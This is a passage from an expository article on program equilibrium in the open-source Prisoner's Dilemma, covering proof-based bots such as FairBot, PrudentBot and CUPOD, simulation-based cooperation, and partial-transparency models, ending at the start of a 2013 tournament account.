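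Duclaux and colleagues proved what each program would output if its search were completed. They didn't run the programs against each other, because the searches, though finite, are impractically long. Their work makes it much less likely that the theory contains a hidden mistake, but it doesn't answer Critch and colleagues' question about running two FairBots on an ordinary computer.

### FairBot against CUPOD

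The formalization also settles what happens when Alice submits FairBot(k) and Bob submits CUPOD(k), a question that had been open since at least 2022. Alice's program searches for a proof that Bob's cooperates, and Bob's searches for a proof that Alice's defects. Neither statement is self-fulfilling in the way Löb's theorem requires.

Critch and colleagues conjectured that FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates. They considered an argument from symmetry, since swapping C and D in FairBot's code gives CUPOD's code, but they saw a gap in it. Both programs use the same proof checker, and swapping the letters in the programs doesn't swap them inside the checker. A proof that a program outputs C might therefore be longer than the corresponding proof that its swapped version outputs D, so one search could succeed where the other failed.

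Duclaux and colleagues close the gap by designing a system that treats C and D exactly alike. Its axiom doesn't specify which symbol stands for 0 and which for 1. Exchanging C and D throughout any proof gives another valid proof with the same number of symbols. They call this exchange *transposition*.

The researchers name each program with an expression that contains the symbols C and D, so that exchanging the two symbols turns the name of FairBot into the name of CUPOD. Arithmetic normally refers to a program by its Gödel number, but the exchange would leave that number unchanged, and the sentence would still be about the original program.

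Now let x be FairBot's output in this match and y be CUPOD's.

1. Exchange C and D in both programs. Alice now has CUPOD, and Bob has FairBot.
2. Each search succeeds or fails exactly as it did before, because every proof has a mirror image of the same length. Alice's program therefore outputs the opposite of x.
3. But this is the original match with the players' seats exchanged, so Alice's program, which is now CUPOD, outputs y.
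4. So y is the opposite of x, and the original outcome is either (C,D) or (D,C).
5. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, which rules out (C,D).

The outcome is (D,C), as Critch and colleagues conjectured, so Alice gets 3 and Bob gets 0. Unlike the result for two FairBots, this one holds for every k, because the argument does not depend on any proof fitting within the limit.

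In this match, FairBot searches for a proof that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD searches for a proof that FairBot defects. Both claims are true, but neither program can prove its claim in k symbols, so each takes its default action. FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates, which leaves CUPOD with the worse payoff.

The proof depends on the system having this exact symmetry. If writing C took one more character than writing D, a proof could fit within the limit while its mirror image exceeded it, and line 2 would no longer follow. The theorem doesn't rule out that such a small change would reverse the outcome, though that would be surprising.

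### When a proof depends on a failed search

A successful search is easy to confirm by checking the proof it found, while a failed search produces no proof to check. For a particular k, the system can always prove that a failed search fails, since there are only finitely many texts to examine, but that proof may be longer than k.

A proof that a limited search fails sometimes has to be longer than the search's own limit. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program they call AntiBot, which looks for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be wrong. So the search fails, and AntiBot defects. A proof that the search fails would also be a proof that AntiBot defects, so AntiBot would have found it if it had k symbols or fewer. Any such proof must therefore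 be longer than k symbols.

The limit on proof length can prevent FairBot from recognizing a program that cooperates with it. Suppose Bob submits what Duclaux and colleagues call CupodTrollBot, a program that cooperates with everyone except CUPOD. It looks for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent's text is CUPOD's, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against FairBot(k), it finds no such proof and cooperates. But to cooperate in return, FairBot has to prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot's search, which has the same limit, fails.

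Listing every text would take far more than k symbols. There is a shorter route. FairBot's text is different from CUPOD's, so a proof that they are the same would give the system a contradiction. It would therefore be enough to prove that the system contains no contradiction of about k symbols. According to Duclaux and colleagues, nobody knows whether such a proof can itself be about k symbols long, a question they call the *bounded consistency problem*. Harvey Friedman and Pudlák showed that a proof ruling out contradictions of up to n symbols needs at least n^ε symbols, for some ε above zero. This lower bound could be far below n, so it doesn't decide the question.

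If FairBot finds a proof that Bob's program cooperates, adding a few lines turns it into a proof, about k symbols long, that the system has no contradiction of about k symbols. Showing that the two programs reach (C,C) is therefore at least as hard as solving the bounded consistency problem. If FairBot finds no proof, it defects even though Bob's program cooperates, so the outcome is (D,C) and Bob gets 0.

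Duclaux and colleagues examined all 78 pairings of 12 programs, including each program's match against itself. They determined the outcome of 69, and the other 9 depend on questions of this kind. For those 9, they prove what happens if the search succeeds and what happens if it fails, and by convention they report the outcome for failure.

Two FairBots avoid the difficulty because each responds to a proof that the other finds. PrudentBot can't avoid it so easily because, before cooperating with a FairBot, it has to prove that the FairBot would defect against DefectBot, which the FairBot would do only because its proof search fails.

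## How do these programs treat opponents unlike themselves?

FairBot gives up one unit against CooperateBot, which would have cooperated with it anyway. PrudentBot, the alternative that Barasz and colleagues designed, collects that unit and still cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies. It runs two searches:

```
If PA proves that the other program outputs C against me,
and PA+1 proves that the other program outputs D against DefectBot,
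output C.
Otherwise, output D.
```

PA+1 is Peano Arithmetic (PA) plus an axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot's first search is the same as FairBot's, so for the same reason it cannot be exploited. The second search makes PrudentBot defect against programs that cooperate with everyone.

### PrudentBot against four opponents

Against CooperateBot, PrudentBot's first search succeeds but its second fails, because CooperateBot cooperates even with DefectBot and a sound system can't prove otherwise. PrudentBot therefore defects and gets 3. Against DefectBot, the first search fails, so PrudentBot defects too and both programs get 1.

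FairBot is a harder case because it defects against DefectBot only if PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PrudentBot therefore has to prove that no such proof exists. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot would then cooperate with DefectBot. To rule this out, PrudentBot has to assume that PA is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, PA can't prove its own consistency, but PA+1 has it as an axiom.

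The rest of the argument resembles the one for two FairBots. Let P be "PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot" and F be "FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot".

1. PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA can check this proof, even though it can't prove the extra axiom, so PA proves that PrudentBot's second search succeeds.
2. PrudentBot's action now depends only on its first search, so PA proves □F → P.
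3. From FairBot's code, PA proves □P → F.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "P and F".

Both programs find the proofs they need, and each player gets 2. Two PrudentBots cooperate by the same reasoning, because PA+1 also proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot.

If the second search used PA instead, it would fail against FairBot and against a copy of PrudentBot, so the program would defect against both. PA+2 is PA+1 with the added axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on upwards. Barasz and colleagues point out that using a much higher level for the second search is just as safe and lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs. Suppose Alice's PrudentBot uses PA and PA+1 for its two searches, and Bob's uses PA+1 and PA+2. To show that Bob's program defects against DefectBot, Alice's would have to prove that PA+1 is consistent, which PA+1 can't do, so both programs defect. If Alice had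 chosen PA+100 for the second search, both would have cooperated.

PrudentBot also removes one weakness of the FairBot equilibrium, which is that Bob can switch to CooperateBot without losing any utility. If Alice submits PrudentBot, Bob immediately loses two units by making the same switch.

### Why the second search involves a third program

Barasz and colleagues prove that a simpler test, which looks only at how the opponent treats the program itself, can't work. The program therefore also tests the opponent against DefectBot.

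Their theorem is about *modal agents*, programs whose actions depend only on what they can prove about their opponent's behavior towards them and towards simpler modal agents. A modal agent has rank 0 if it checks only the opponent's behavior towards it. FairBot has rank 0, but PrudentBot doesn't, because it also checks what the opponent does against DefectBot. The theorem is that every modal agent of rank 0 that reaches mutual cooperation with FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot.

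Suppose a rank-0 agent X and FairBot cooperate with each other. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that X cooperates with it, so such a proof exists. PA can verify that proof, so it also proves that FairBot cooperates with X. PA proves the same about CooperateBot. X's action depends only on what is provable about how its opponent treats it, which is the same for both opponents, so X must also cooperate with CooperateBot.

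The theorem need not hold for a program that compares texts. Such a program could defect against CooperateBot's exact text and otherwise behave like FairBot, but it would cooperate with CooperateBot again if someone added a comment to CooperateBot's code.

PrudentBot's test can also prevent mutual cooperation. Suppose Bob's program cooperates with DefectBot's exact text and treats every other opponent as FairBot would. FairBot and this program cooperate with each other. PrudentBot defects because its second search fails, and both players get 1 when they could have had 2.

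### Five programs compared

The table gives each row program's payoff against each column program, assuming that the programs can search through proofs of any length.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
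| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

PrudentBot has the highest total, and it does at least as well as any other program in the table against every opponent except CliqueBot. But the ranking depends on which programs are in the field. With three CliqueBots instead of one, CliqueBot wins with 12 to PrudentBot's 11. If CooperateBot is removed, FairBot and PrudentBot tie at 6.

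PrudentBot's lead may also depend on unlimited computing power. Critch and colleagues asked whether a version with a limit on proof length exists. Duclaux and colleagues built one that uses the same proof system and length limit for both of its searches. It exploits CooperateBot as intended, but whether it cooperates with FairBot or a copy of itself depends on the answer to the bounded consistency problem.

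If the proofs it needs are too long, the bounded PrudentBot defects against all five programs. Its total and FairBot's both fall to 7, the same as DefectBot's, and CliqueBot comes first with 8. This result doesn't rule out a bounded design that uses a stronger system for the second search, as the original does.

### Why no program is best against every opponent

Any program can meet an opponent that defects only against that program's text. Duclaux and colleagues include one called DupocTrollBot, which targets FairBot. It cooperates with DefectBot, which gets 3, but defects against FairBot, which gets 1.

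Opponents like this may seem unfair, since they respond to a program's text rather than its behavior. Modal agents can't do that, because they treat any two provably equivalent opponents alike. Even so, no program does as well as possible against every modal agent. TrollBot, from Barasz and colleagues, is a modal agent that cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. The best response to DefectBot is to defect, but any program that does so gets at most 1 from TrollBot. CooperateBot gets 2 from TrollBot but 0 from DefectBot.

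Adding six TrollBots to the field of five would put CooperateBot first, with a score of 16 to PrudentBot's 15. More generally, if two modal agents act differently against the same modal agent, some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

A different difficulty comes from opponents that are willing to cooperate but hard to predict. WaitFairBot has a setting K, and it cooperates if two conditions hold:

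- PA+K proves that the opponent cooperates with it.
- PA+K is consistent.

The second condition is true if PA is sound, so it never changes what WaitFairBot does, but it does change what an opponent can prove. A proof that WaitFairBot cooperates also proves that PA+K is consistent, which PA+K can't prove. PrudentBot's first search uses only PA, so it fails for every K, and both programs defect.

A program that searched for proofs in PA+(K+1) could cooperate with this WaitFairBot, but it would fail to cooperate with one that had a higher K. According to Barasz and colleagues, every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. They left out the proof because of its length. CooperateBot, which doesn't need to prove anything, gets a payoff of 2 against WaitFairBot for every K.

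If we consider only modal agents, we can also miss dangers. JustBot cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. It always acts as FairBot would, so modal agents can't tell the two apart, and none can exploit it. But a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact source code scores 3 against JustBot, which scores 0.

Barasz and colleagues still think PrudentBot is good enough against the modal agents one is likely to meet, since they don't expect a TrollBot or a JustBot to arise naturally. They leave open whether anyone can turn this judgment about likely opponents into a precise standard.

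### Programs that prove conditionals

FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates. Critch and colleagues also study CIMCIC ("Cooperate If My Cooperation Implies Cooperation"), which looks for a proof of a weaker statement, "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". It cooperates if it finds one within its length limit, and defects otherwise.

CIMCIC is unexploitable because it cooperates only after proving that if it cooperates, its opponent does too. Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other when their limits are large enough, even though each must first prove something about the other, and so do CIMCIC and FairBot. A short proof of mutual cooperation can be extended by a few lines into a proof of the condition each program searches for, so the bounded version of Löb's theorem applies.

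Like FairBot, CIMCIC gets only 2 from CooperateBot. CooperateBot always cooperates, which makes "If I cooperate, it cooperates" true, because an "if … then" statement in logic doesn't require the first part to cause the second. "If I defect, it cooperates" is also true, but CIMCIC never checks it. The theorem about rank-0 agents predicts this result, because a modal agent that also considers its own action still has rank 0.

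The logical conditional causes more trouble for DIMCID, "Defect If My Cooperation Implies Defection". This program defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. Critch and colleagues present it as a way to preempt exploitation. In one of their easy examples, it cooperates with CooperateBot.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that this example is wrong, and that DIMCID defects against every program when its limit is large enough. Let p be "DIMCID defects" and q be "its opponent defects". A logical conditional is true whenever its first half is false or its second half is true, so "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects" is equivalent to "p or q".

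1. Suppose p has a short proof. Then "p or q" has a proof that is only slightly longer.
2. DIMCID finds that proof and defects, so p is true.
3. A short enough proof of p would therefore make p true. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, p is provable for every large enough limit, and DIMCID defects.

The argument does not use q, so it holds whatever the opponent does. DIMCID therefore always defects, as DefectBot does, but only after a long computation. It defects even against CooperateBot, which would never exploit it, and gets 3.

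The proof also shows that FairBot and DIMCID defect against each other, which resolves a problem that Critch and colleagues had listed as open. Since DIMCID defects, FairBot can't prove that DIMCID cooperates, so it defects too and both get 1.

Another of their problems, CUPOD against CIMCIC, remains open. CUPOD never defects against a cooperator, which leaves three possible outcomes. Duclaux and colleagues show how the outcome depends on which of the two programs' proof searches succeed. If both searches fail, CUPOD cooperates and CIMCIC defects. They also show that proving either search succeeds would be at least as hard as solving the bounded consistency problem.

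### Do different designs cooperate with each other?

CliqueBots defect against each other if their code differs. The later programs would have a similar problem if each cooperated only with others of its own design. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) examines four designs: FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and ε-grounded FairBot. The last cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent's program and copies its move.

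With one adjustment to PrudentBot, every pair of these designs reaches mutual cooperation, whereas CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. Each cooperating pair is also a program equilibrium, provided ε is small enough that a player can't gain by defecting against ε-grounded FairBot.

CIMCIC can prove "if I cooperate, it cooperates" directly from ε-grounded FairBot's code, without Löb's theorem, because that program either cooperates outright or copies CIMCIC's action. FairBot needs the theorem because it has to prove that its opponent cooperates, and the opponent's action depends on FairBot's own.

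PrudentBot needs the adjustment because ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. The original PrudentBot can't prove that ε-grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects. Oesterheld's version requires only that the opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. If ε is 0.05, for example, they cooperate when θ is 0.9 but not when it is 0.99.

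Oesterheld finds these results reassuring because people who solve the problem in different ways can still cooperate. This is progress over CliqueBot, but the proofs mostly ignore limits on proof length. In Duclaux and colleagues' bounded system, PrudentBot's cooperation with FairBot and with CIMCIC is still unproven. All four designs also aim to avoid being exploited. CUPOD, which aims to avoid exploiting others, cooperates with FairBot, but FairBot defects against it.

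### Should a program exploit CooperateBot?

Some readers see FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot as a virtue, since FairBot doesn't exploit a program that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues suspect that these readers are picturing CooperateBot as a trusting person, and offer a deliberately silly example to discourage this.

Suppose you have a cold and must decide whether to go out, which would infect your friends, or stay at home, which you would prefer. The virus has a "choice" too, because it could mutate and put you in the hospital, where it would have a small chance of starting a full outbreak. Cold viruses are very unlikely to do this. With suitable payoffs, the situation is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which going out is your cooperative move and the virus plays CooperateBot. Hardly anyone would cooperate by infecting their friends just because the virus didn't mutate.

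Almost anything that takes no account of your choice could be a CooperateBot in some suitable game. Barasz and colleagues accept that a virus would be a different case if it could predict your behavior and mutate accordingly. You might then have reason to bargain with it, but it would no longer be a CooperateBot. If you cared about viruses as much as about your friends, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

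The argument for defecting against CooperateBot is hard to answer in a single match with an accurate payoff table. The payoffs already include any sympathy for CooperateBot's author, and defecting still yields 3 instead of 2. The better reasons for cooperating with CooperateBot come from other opponents that read the same source code.

TitForTatBot, one of the programs in Duclaux and colleagues' collection, runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the opponent's move. It cooperates with FairBot, which gets 2, and defects against PrudentBot, which gets 1. Each TitForTatBot therefore cancels the one-unit advantage that PrudentBot gains over FairBot from each CooperateBot. If two TitForTatBots join the field of five, FairBot comes first with 12 and PrudentBot gets 11. TitForTatBot also seems less contrived than TrollBot, since people often judge strangers by how they treat someone who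 can't retaliate.

A designer who chooses a bounded PrudentBot over FairBot gains one unit from each CooperateBot but, because of the bounded consistency problem, may lose one in every match with a FairBot. PrudentBot also has to run a second search.

On the other side, sparing CooperateBots can make life easier for defectors. Suppose a fraction x of a large population plays CooperateBot and the rest play FairBot. Everyone gets 2 in every match. A newcomer that plays DefectBot expects

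3x + (1 − x) = 1 + 2x

This is more than 2 if CooperateBots make up over half the population. FairBots do nothing to keep CooperateBots below half, because they cooperate with them just as they do with each other.

A PrudentBot newcomer expects 3x + 2(1 − x) = 2 + x, which is more than the residents get whenever there are any CooperateBots. If successful programs spread, PrudentBots will become more common, and CooperateBots will do worse because they get nothing against PrudentBots. Critch and colleagues suggest that PrudentBots could drive CooperateBots out of a population, which would make it harder for DefectBots to survive. A DefectBot among only FairBots and PrudentBots gets 1 in every match, while the others get 2 from each other.

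## Can programs cooperate by simulation, or with only partial sight of each other?

Running an opponent and copying its move is simpler than proving something about it, but two programs that do this never stop. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this by giving the program a small random chance of stopping. His program is the ε-grounded FairBot of the last section:

```
With probability ε, output C.
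Otherwise, run the other program against me and output what it outputs.
```

Suppose Alice and Bob both submit it. Alice's program usually runs Bob's, which usually runs Alice's, and so on, but each program has a probability ε of ending the chain. The chance that the chain goes beyond n programs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. Its expected length, counting the first program, is 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, the average is 10 programs, and only about one chain in 38,000 is longer than 100.

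The last program in the chain outputs C, and every program above it copies that move. Alice's program therefore always cooperates, however long its chain is. Bob's program starts a separate chain, which also ends in C.

Only one of the two programs needs the random step. In a later note, Oesterheld allows one player's ε to be zero, which makes that player's program a pure copier. The chain of simulations then ends in a run of the other player's program.

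### When defecting doesn't pay

Suppose Alice submits ε-grounded FairBot and Bob submits a program that defects against it with probability x. Alice's program defects only if it skips the random step and its run of Bob's program comes out as D, which has probability (1 − ε)x. Bob starts with 2 units, gains one when he defects and loses two when Alice's program does. His expected payoff is

2 + x − 2(1 − ε)x = 2 + x(2ε − 1)

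If ε is below 1/2, the bracket is negative and Bob does best with x = 0. If ε is exactly 1/2, he gets 2 whatever he does. So two ε-grounded FairBots are a program equilibrium in the two-for-one game whenever ε is above zero and at most 1/2. Responsiveness here is 1 − ε, so this is the same threshold of 1/2 as before. Oesterheld's note gives a limit of 2/3 because it uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, where a defection destroys three units to gain one.

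With ε = 0.1, a program that always defects gets 1.2 against Alice's program, while one that always cooperates gets 2. Alice's program gets 0.9 against the constant defector, slightly less than the 1 it would get by always defecting. Strictly speaking, then, it can be exploited, because one time in ten it cooperates without simulating its opponent, and a defector then gets 3. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the chains of simulation longer.

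Oesterheld compares the program with tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The random step corresponds to the first round. A game that ends with probability 0.1 after each round lasts ten rounds on average. Over ten rounds against tit for tat, a constant defector gets 3 units in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 12. That is 1.2 per round, the same as the defector's payoff in the program game. Oesterheld's construction also converts other strategies into programs, as long as they respond only to the opponent's last move.

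### Simulation compared with proof

In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan (2026) objects that two ε-grounded FairBots waste time repeatedly simulating each other when the result is never in doubt. A proof of mutual cooperation has the same length however small ε is. Oesterheld largely agrees, and suggests that a compiler could detect that each program in the chain only copies the next, and skip to the answer.

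The wasted computation is small compared with a blind search for proofs. With ε = 0.1, a program makes about nine calls. The difference is greatest against DefectBot, because FairBot(k) has to exhaust its search, while ε-grounded FairBot only has to run DefectBot once.

A program can also run code that nobody knows how to analyze. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a large neural network, where it may be impossible to prove anything about the output. They also value simulation because it treats any two programs the same if they behave the same.

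However, a proof covers everything the opponent might do, while a simulation is a single sample. This makes no difference in the two-for-one game, where Bob's gain from his own defections and his loss from Alice's simply add up. It matters in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 10, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose Alice's ε is close to zero and Bob's program defects one time in three, at random. Alice's program runs Bob's with fresh random numbers, so it also defects about one time in three, but usually not at the same time. The four outcomes then have these probabilities:

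| Bob | Alice | Probability | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | 4/9 | 3 |
| D | C | 2/9 | 10 |
| C | D | 2/9 | 0 |
| D | D | 1/9 | 1 |

Bob expects 33/9, or about 3.67, which is more than the 3 he would get by always cooperating. So two ε-grounded FairBots with a small ε are not an equilibrium in that game, but two FairBots are. A FairBot can't prove that Bob's randomizing program cooperates, so it defects.

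Simulation also has to be mutual. In 2023, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer studied games in which one player can give up some utility to simulate the other before choosing. This can help when the only obstacle to cooperation is doubt about whether the simulated player can be trusted. It doesn't help in the two-for-one game, because each player still gains one unit by defecting, even when one of them knows the other's move.

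### A reason to spare CooperateBot

Like FairBot, ε-grounded FairBot gives up a unit by cooperating with CooperateBot. Oesterheld told Filan that it is not obvious how bad this is, because an opponent who understands the game might submit CooperateBot as part of a larger plan.

Suppose Bob draws his program at random from an endless list. Program 0 is CooperateBot. Program 1 runs Alice's program against program 0 and copies Alice's move, program 2 does the same with program 1, and so on. If Alice's program defects against one of these, she gains one unit there but loses two against the next program.

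Let each program be 1 − ε times as likely as the one before it. If Alice's program defects against a program that Bob submits with probability p, her expected payoff changes by

p − 2(1 − ε)p = p(2ε − 1)

This is negative when ε is below 1/2, so Alice should cooperate with every program on the list, including CooperateBot. The expression is the same as before because the list is ε-grounded FairBot unrolled, except that Bob makes the random choice instead of his program.

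The argument depends on who submitted CooperateBot. Oesterheld accepts that if its author probably misunderstood the game, the sensible response is to defect. A program would then need a way to tell careful opponents from careless ones, and Filan worries that programs that classify opponents differently could defect against each other.

Simulation shows what the opponent does against one's own program as written. The natural test would be whether the opponent would still cooperate if that program defected, but simulation doesn't answer this directly, because a version altered to defect is a different program.

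### More players and longer memories

The random step stops the recursion only if each program starts at most one new simulation on average. With three players, a program would naturally run both of its opponents, so each run starts an average of 2(1 − ε) more. When ε is below 1/2, that average is above 1, and the simulations can multiply faster than they finish. Cooper and colleagues call this a "hydra of simulations". The same problem prevents a program from using strategies that look back over several rounds, such as grim trigger.

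They solve it by giving every program the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. The first number below 0.1 is in third place, so each program acts as though two rounds had already happened. To find out what happened in them, it runs all the programs on shortened lists:

1. With the first two numbers removed, the list begins with 0.04, and every program makes its opening move at once.
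2. With only the first number removed, the list begins 0.35, 0.04. Every program acts as though one round had happened, and runs the others on the list in step 1 to find out what they did.
3. The original program now has a two-round history for every player and chooses its move.

All the simulations stop at the same number, however many there are, but they repeat each other's computations. Cooper and colleagues prove that the expected running time is infinite when at least two of the programs have ε below 1/2, even though the programs stop with probability 1. If the programs store and reuse each result, the expected time is finite and grows only polynomially as ε shrinks, provided that choosing a move from the history doesn't take too long.

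With the shared list, these programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than the others could hold that player to. These include nearly all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's folk theorem, as well as averages that players can reach only by coordinating their random choices. However, the programs require more coordination in advance. They have to draw on the same random source, and they match a repeated game exactly only if they use the same ε. If their values of ε differ slightly, the programs still stop, but the outcome is harder to predict.

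Cooper and colleagues prove that, without a shared list, simulation can't achieve every outcome covered by the folk theorem. In their example, three pirates each get 10 gold pieces if all cooperate. A pirate whose program defects with probability 3/4 gets at least 10.65 pieces on average, whatever punishments the other programs contain, because their simulations don't reveal when the real defection happens. Bob exploited the same weakness in the game with payoffs of 10, 3, 1 and 0.

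The two-for-one game avoids the problem because each player's payoff, 2 + d₁ − 2d₂, is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. Cooper and colleagues prove that in such games, simulation with only independent random numbers can sustain every feasible pair of payoffs above the punishment level, which here means more than 1 for each player.

### Signals and leaks

All the programs so far can read or run their opponent's complete code, but cooperation may be possible with much less information. In *Similarity-based Cooperative Equilibrium* (2023), Oesterheld and four colleagues let each program observe a single number measuring how similar the two programs are, and prove that this can sustain mutual cooperation.

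A simplified version shows how reliable the number must be. Suppose Alice's program receives a signal about Bob's program, either "similar" or "different", and cooperates only if the signal is "similar". If Bob submits the same program as Alice, each program receives "similar" with probability s, and he expects 1 + s. If he submits DefectBot, Alice's program receives "similar" by mistake with probability m, and he expects 1 + 2m. Bob therefore gains nothing by submitting DefectBot if s is at least 2m. With s = 0.9 and m = 0.3, he expects 1.9 from matching Alice and 1.6 from defecting. If m rises to 0.5, he expects 2 from defecting, which is more than he gets by matching her.

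People also leak information about their intentions through their faces, habits and reputations. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass call players *translucent* if they believe that changing their own strategy might cause others to change theirs. Valerio Capraro and Halpern use the idea to explain why people cooperate in social dilemmas.

In the two-for-one game, suppose Alice plans to cooperate and thinks Bob will do the same with probability β. She thinks that if she switched to defecting, a cooperative Bob would notice with probability α and defect in return. Switching would gain her one unit but lose her an expected 2αβ units, so she should cooperate if αβ is at least 1/2. With α = 0.8, she needs to be at least 62.5 percent confident that Bob is cooperative.

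The product αβ is Alice's estimate of responsiveness. Unlike an equilibrium between programs, this account requires only that she believes her intentions might leak. Two people in truly separate cells could cooperate because they mistakenly believe their intentions might leak.

### When a signal is useless

Duclaux and colleagues give a general model of partial information. Each player chooses from a fixed set of programs, which always includes CooperateBot and DefectBot. A program receives a *belief* about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief lists the programs the opponent might be, with a probability for each. The opponent's actual program determines the belief, but several programs may produce the same one.

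At one extreme, every program produces the same belief, so choosing a program amounts to choosing C or D. At the other extreme, the belief identifies the opponent with certainty, and the result is the program game again.

Bob has *undetectable deviations* if, for any program he might submit, any belief it might receive and either action, he can switch to a program that takes that action given that belief and produces the same belief in Alice's program. The model's main theorem is that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure (non-randomized) program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game.

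The proof is short. Suppose two programs were an equilibrium and both cooperated.

1. Bob can switch to a program that defects on the belief it receives and looks the same to Alice's program.
2. Alice's program receives the same belief as before, so it still outputs C.
3. Bob gets 3 instead of 2, so the original pair was not an equilibrium.

In the two-for-one game, both players defect in equilibrium if even one of them has undetectable deviations. In any equilibrium where Bob has them, he must be defecting, so Alice gets 1 if her program defects and 0 if it cooperates. She can guarantee at least 1 by submitting DefectBot, so her program must defect too.

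By the theorem, cooperation in the program game requires that Bob be unable to change what his program does in this match without changing the signal Alice receives. A signal that reveals the program's author, its language and most of its code does not help Alice if it fails this condition. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of a signal that tells Alice's program only how Bob's behaves on a set of test inputs. Bob can then write a program that passes every test and defects whenever it recognizes that the input is not a test.

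The converse doesn't follow, because a signal that would expose some defections may still be too weak to deter them. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more transparency always preserves the equilibria that less transparency allowed.

### How much transparency did cooperation need?

They examined that last question computationally, using eight programs: CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot, CUPOD, TitForTatBot and three others that run their opponent against simple test programs. The payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1, so a player who defected gained one unit and destroyed three of the opponent's. That makes cooperation easier to sustain than in the game where defecting destroys two units to gain one.

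Each program received a belief that gave more probability to programs resembling its real opponent. Duclaux and colleagues measured resemblance in two ways. The behavioral measure counts the opponents against which two programs act differently, and the syntactic measure counts the edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's. They then varied two quantities:

- *Transparency* runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. It is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a random draw from the belief removes, on average.
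- *Caution* is the probability that a program requires before it cooperates. With caution of 0.8, FairBot cooperates if the belief gives at least 80 percent to programs with which it would cooperate if it were certain of facing them.

For each combination, they calculated all the Nash equilibria. They also simulated populations that started with random mixtures of programs. Programs that earned more than average became more common. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full mutual cooperation was an equilibrium.

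| Caution | Behavioral resemblance | Syntactic resemblance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. With behavioral resemblance and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached full cooperation. The same happened at every higher level, although mutual defection remained an equilibrium. When caution is 1, cooperation requires full transparency, because anything less leaves some probability that the opponent is DefectBot.

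Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, with three exceptions under behavioral resemblance. Populations kept cycling among four programs at transparency 0.03 with caution of 0.7, at transparency 0.13 to 0.15 with caution of 0.8, and at transparency 0.34 to 0.37 with caution of 0.9. In these cases, mutual cooperation occurred about a fifth of the time on average.

The single threshold also depends on the table's unproven assumption that FairBot's proof searches fail against two of the other programs. Whether they fail depends on the bounded consistency problem. If they succeed, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but at the higher levels of caution, cooperative equilibria also appear in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps above them where no fully cooperative equilibrium exists.

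The thresholds also shouldn't be read as the amount of information cooperation needs, because the programs use their beliefs inefficiently. Whenever transparency is above zero, both measures of resemblance give the real opponent more probability than any other program, since nothing resembles a program as closely as itself. A program that acted on the most likely candidate would therefore identify its opponent correctly every time, even at a transparency of 0.01. The programs in the experiment instead add up probabilities across all the candidates and compare the total with their level of caution, so the thresholds depend on this rule as well as on the information available.

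## What happened when such programs were written and matched against each other?

In the summer of 2013, Alex Mennen, a member of the online forum LessWrong, held a tournament of the program game. Entrants wrote programs in Scheme, a language well suited to handling other programs' text. Each program played every other program once, with the payoffs of the two-for-one game, and the highest total won half a bitcoin. A program had ten seconds to output a move. If it crashed or ran out of time, it scored as if it had cooperated, and its opponent scored as if it had played against a defector.

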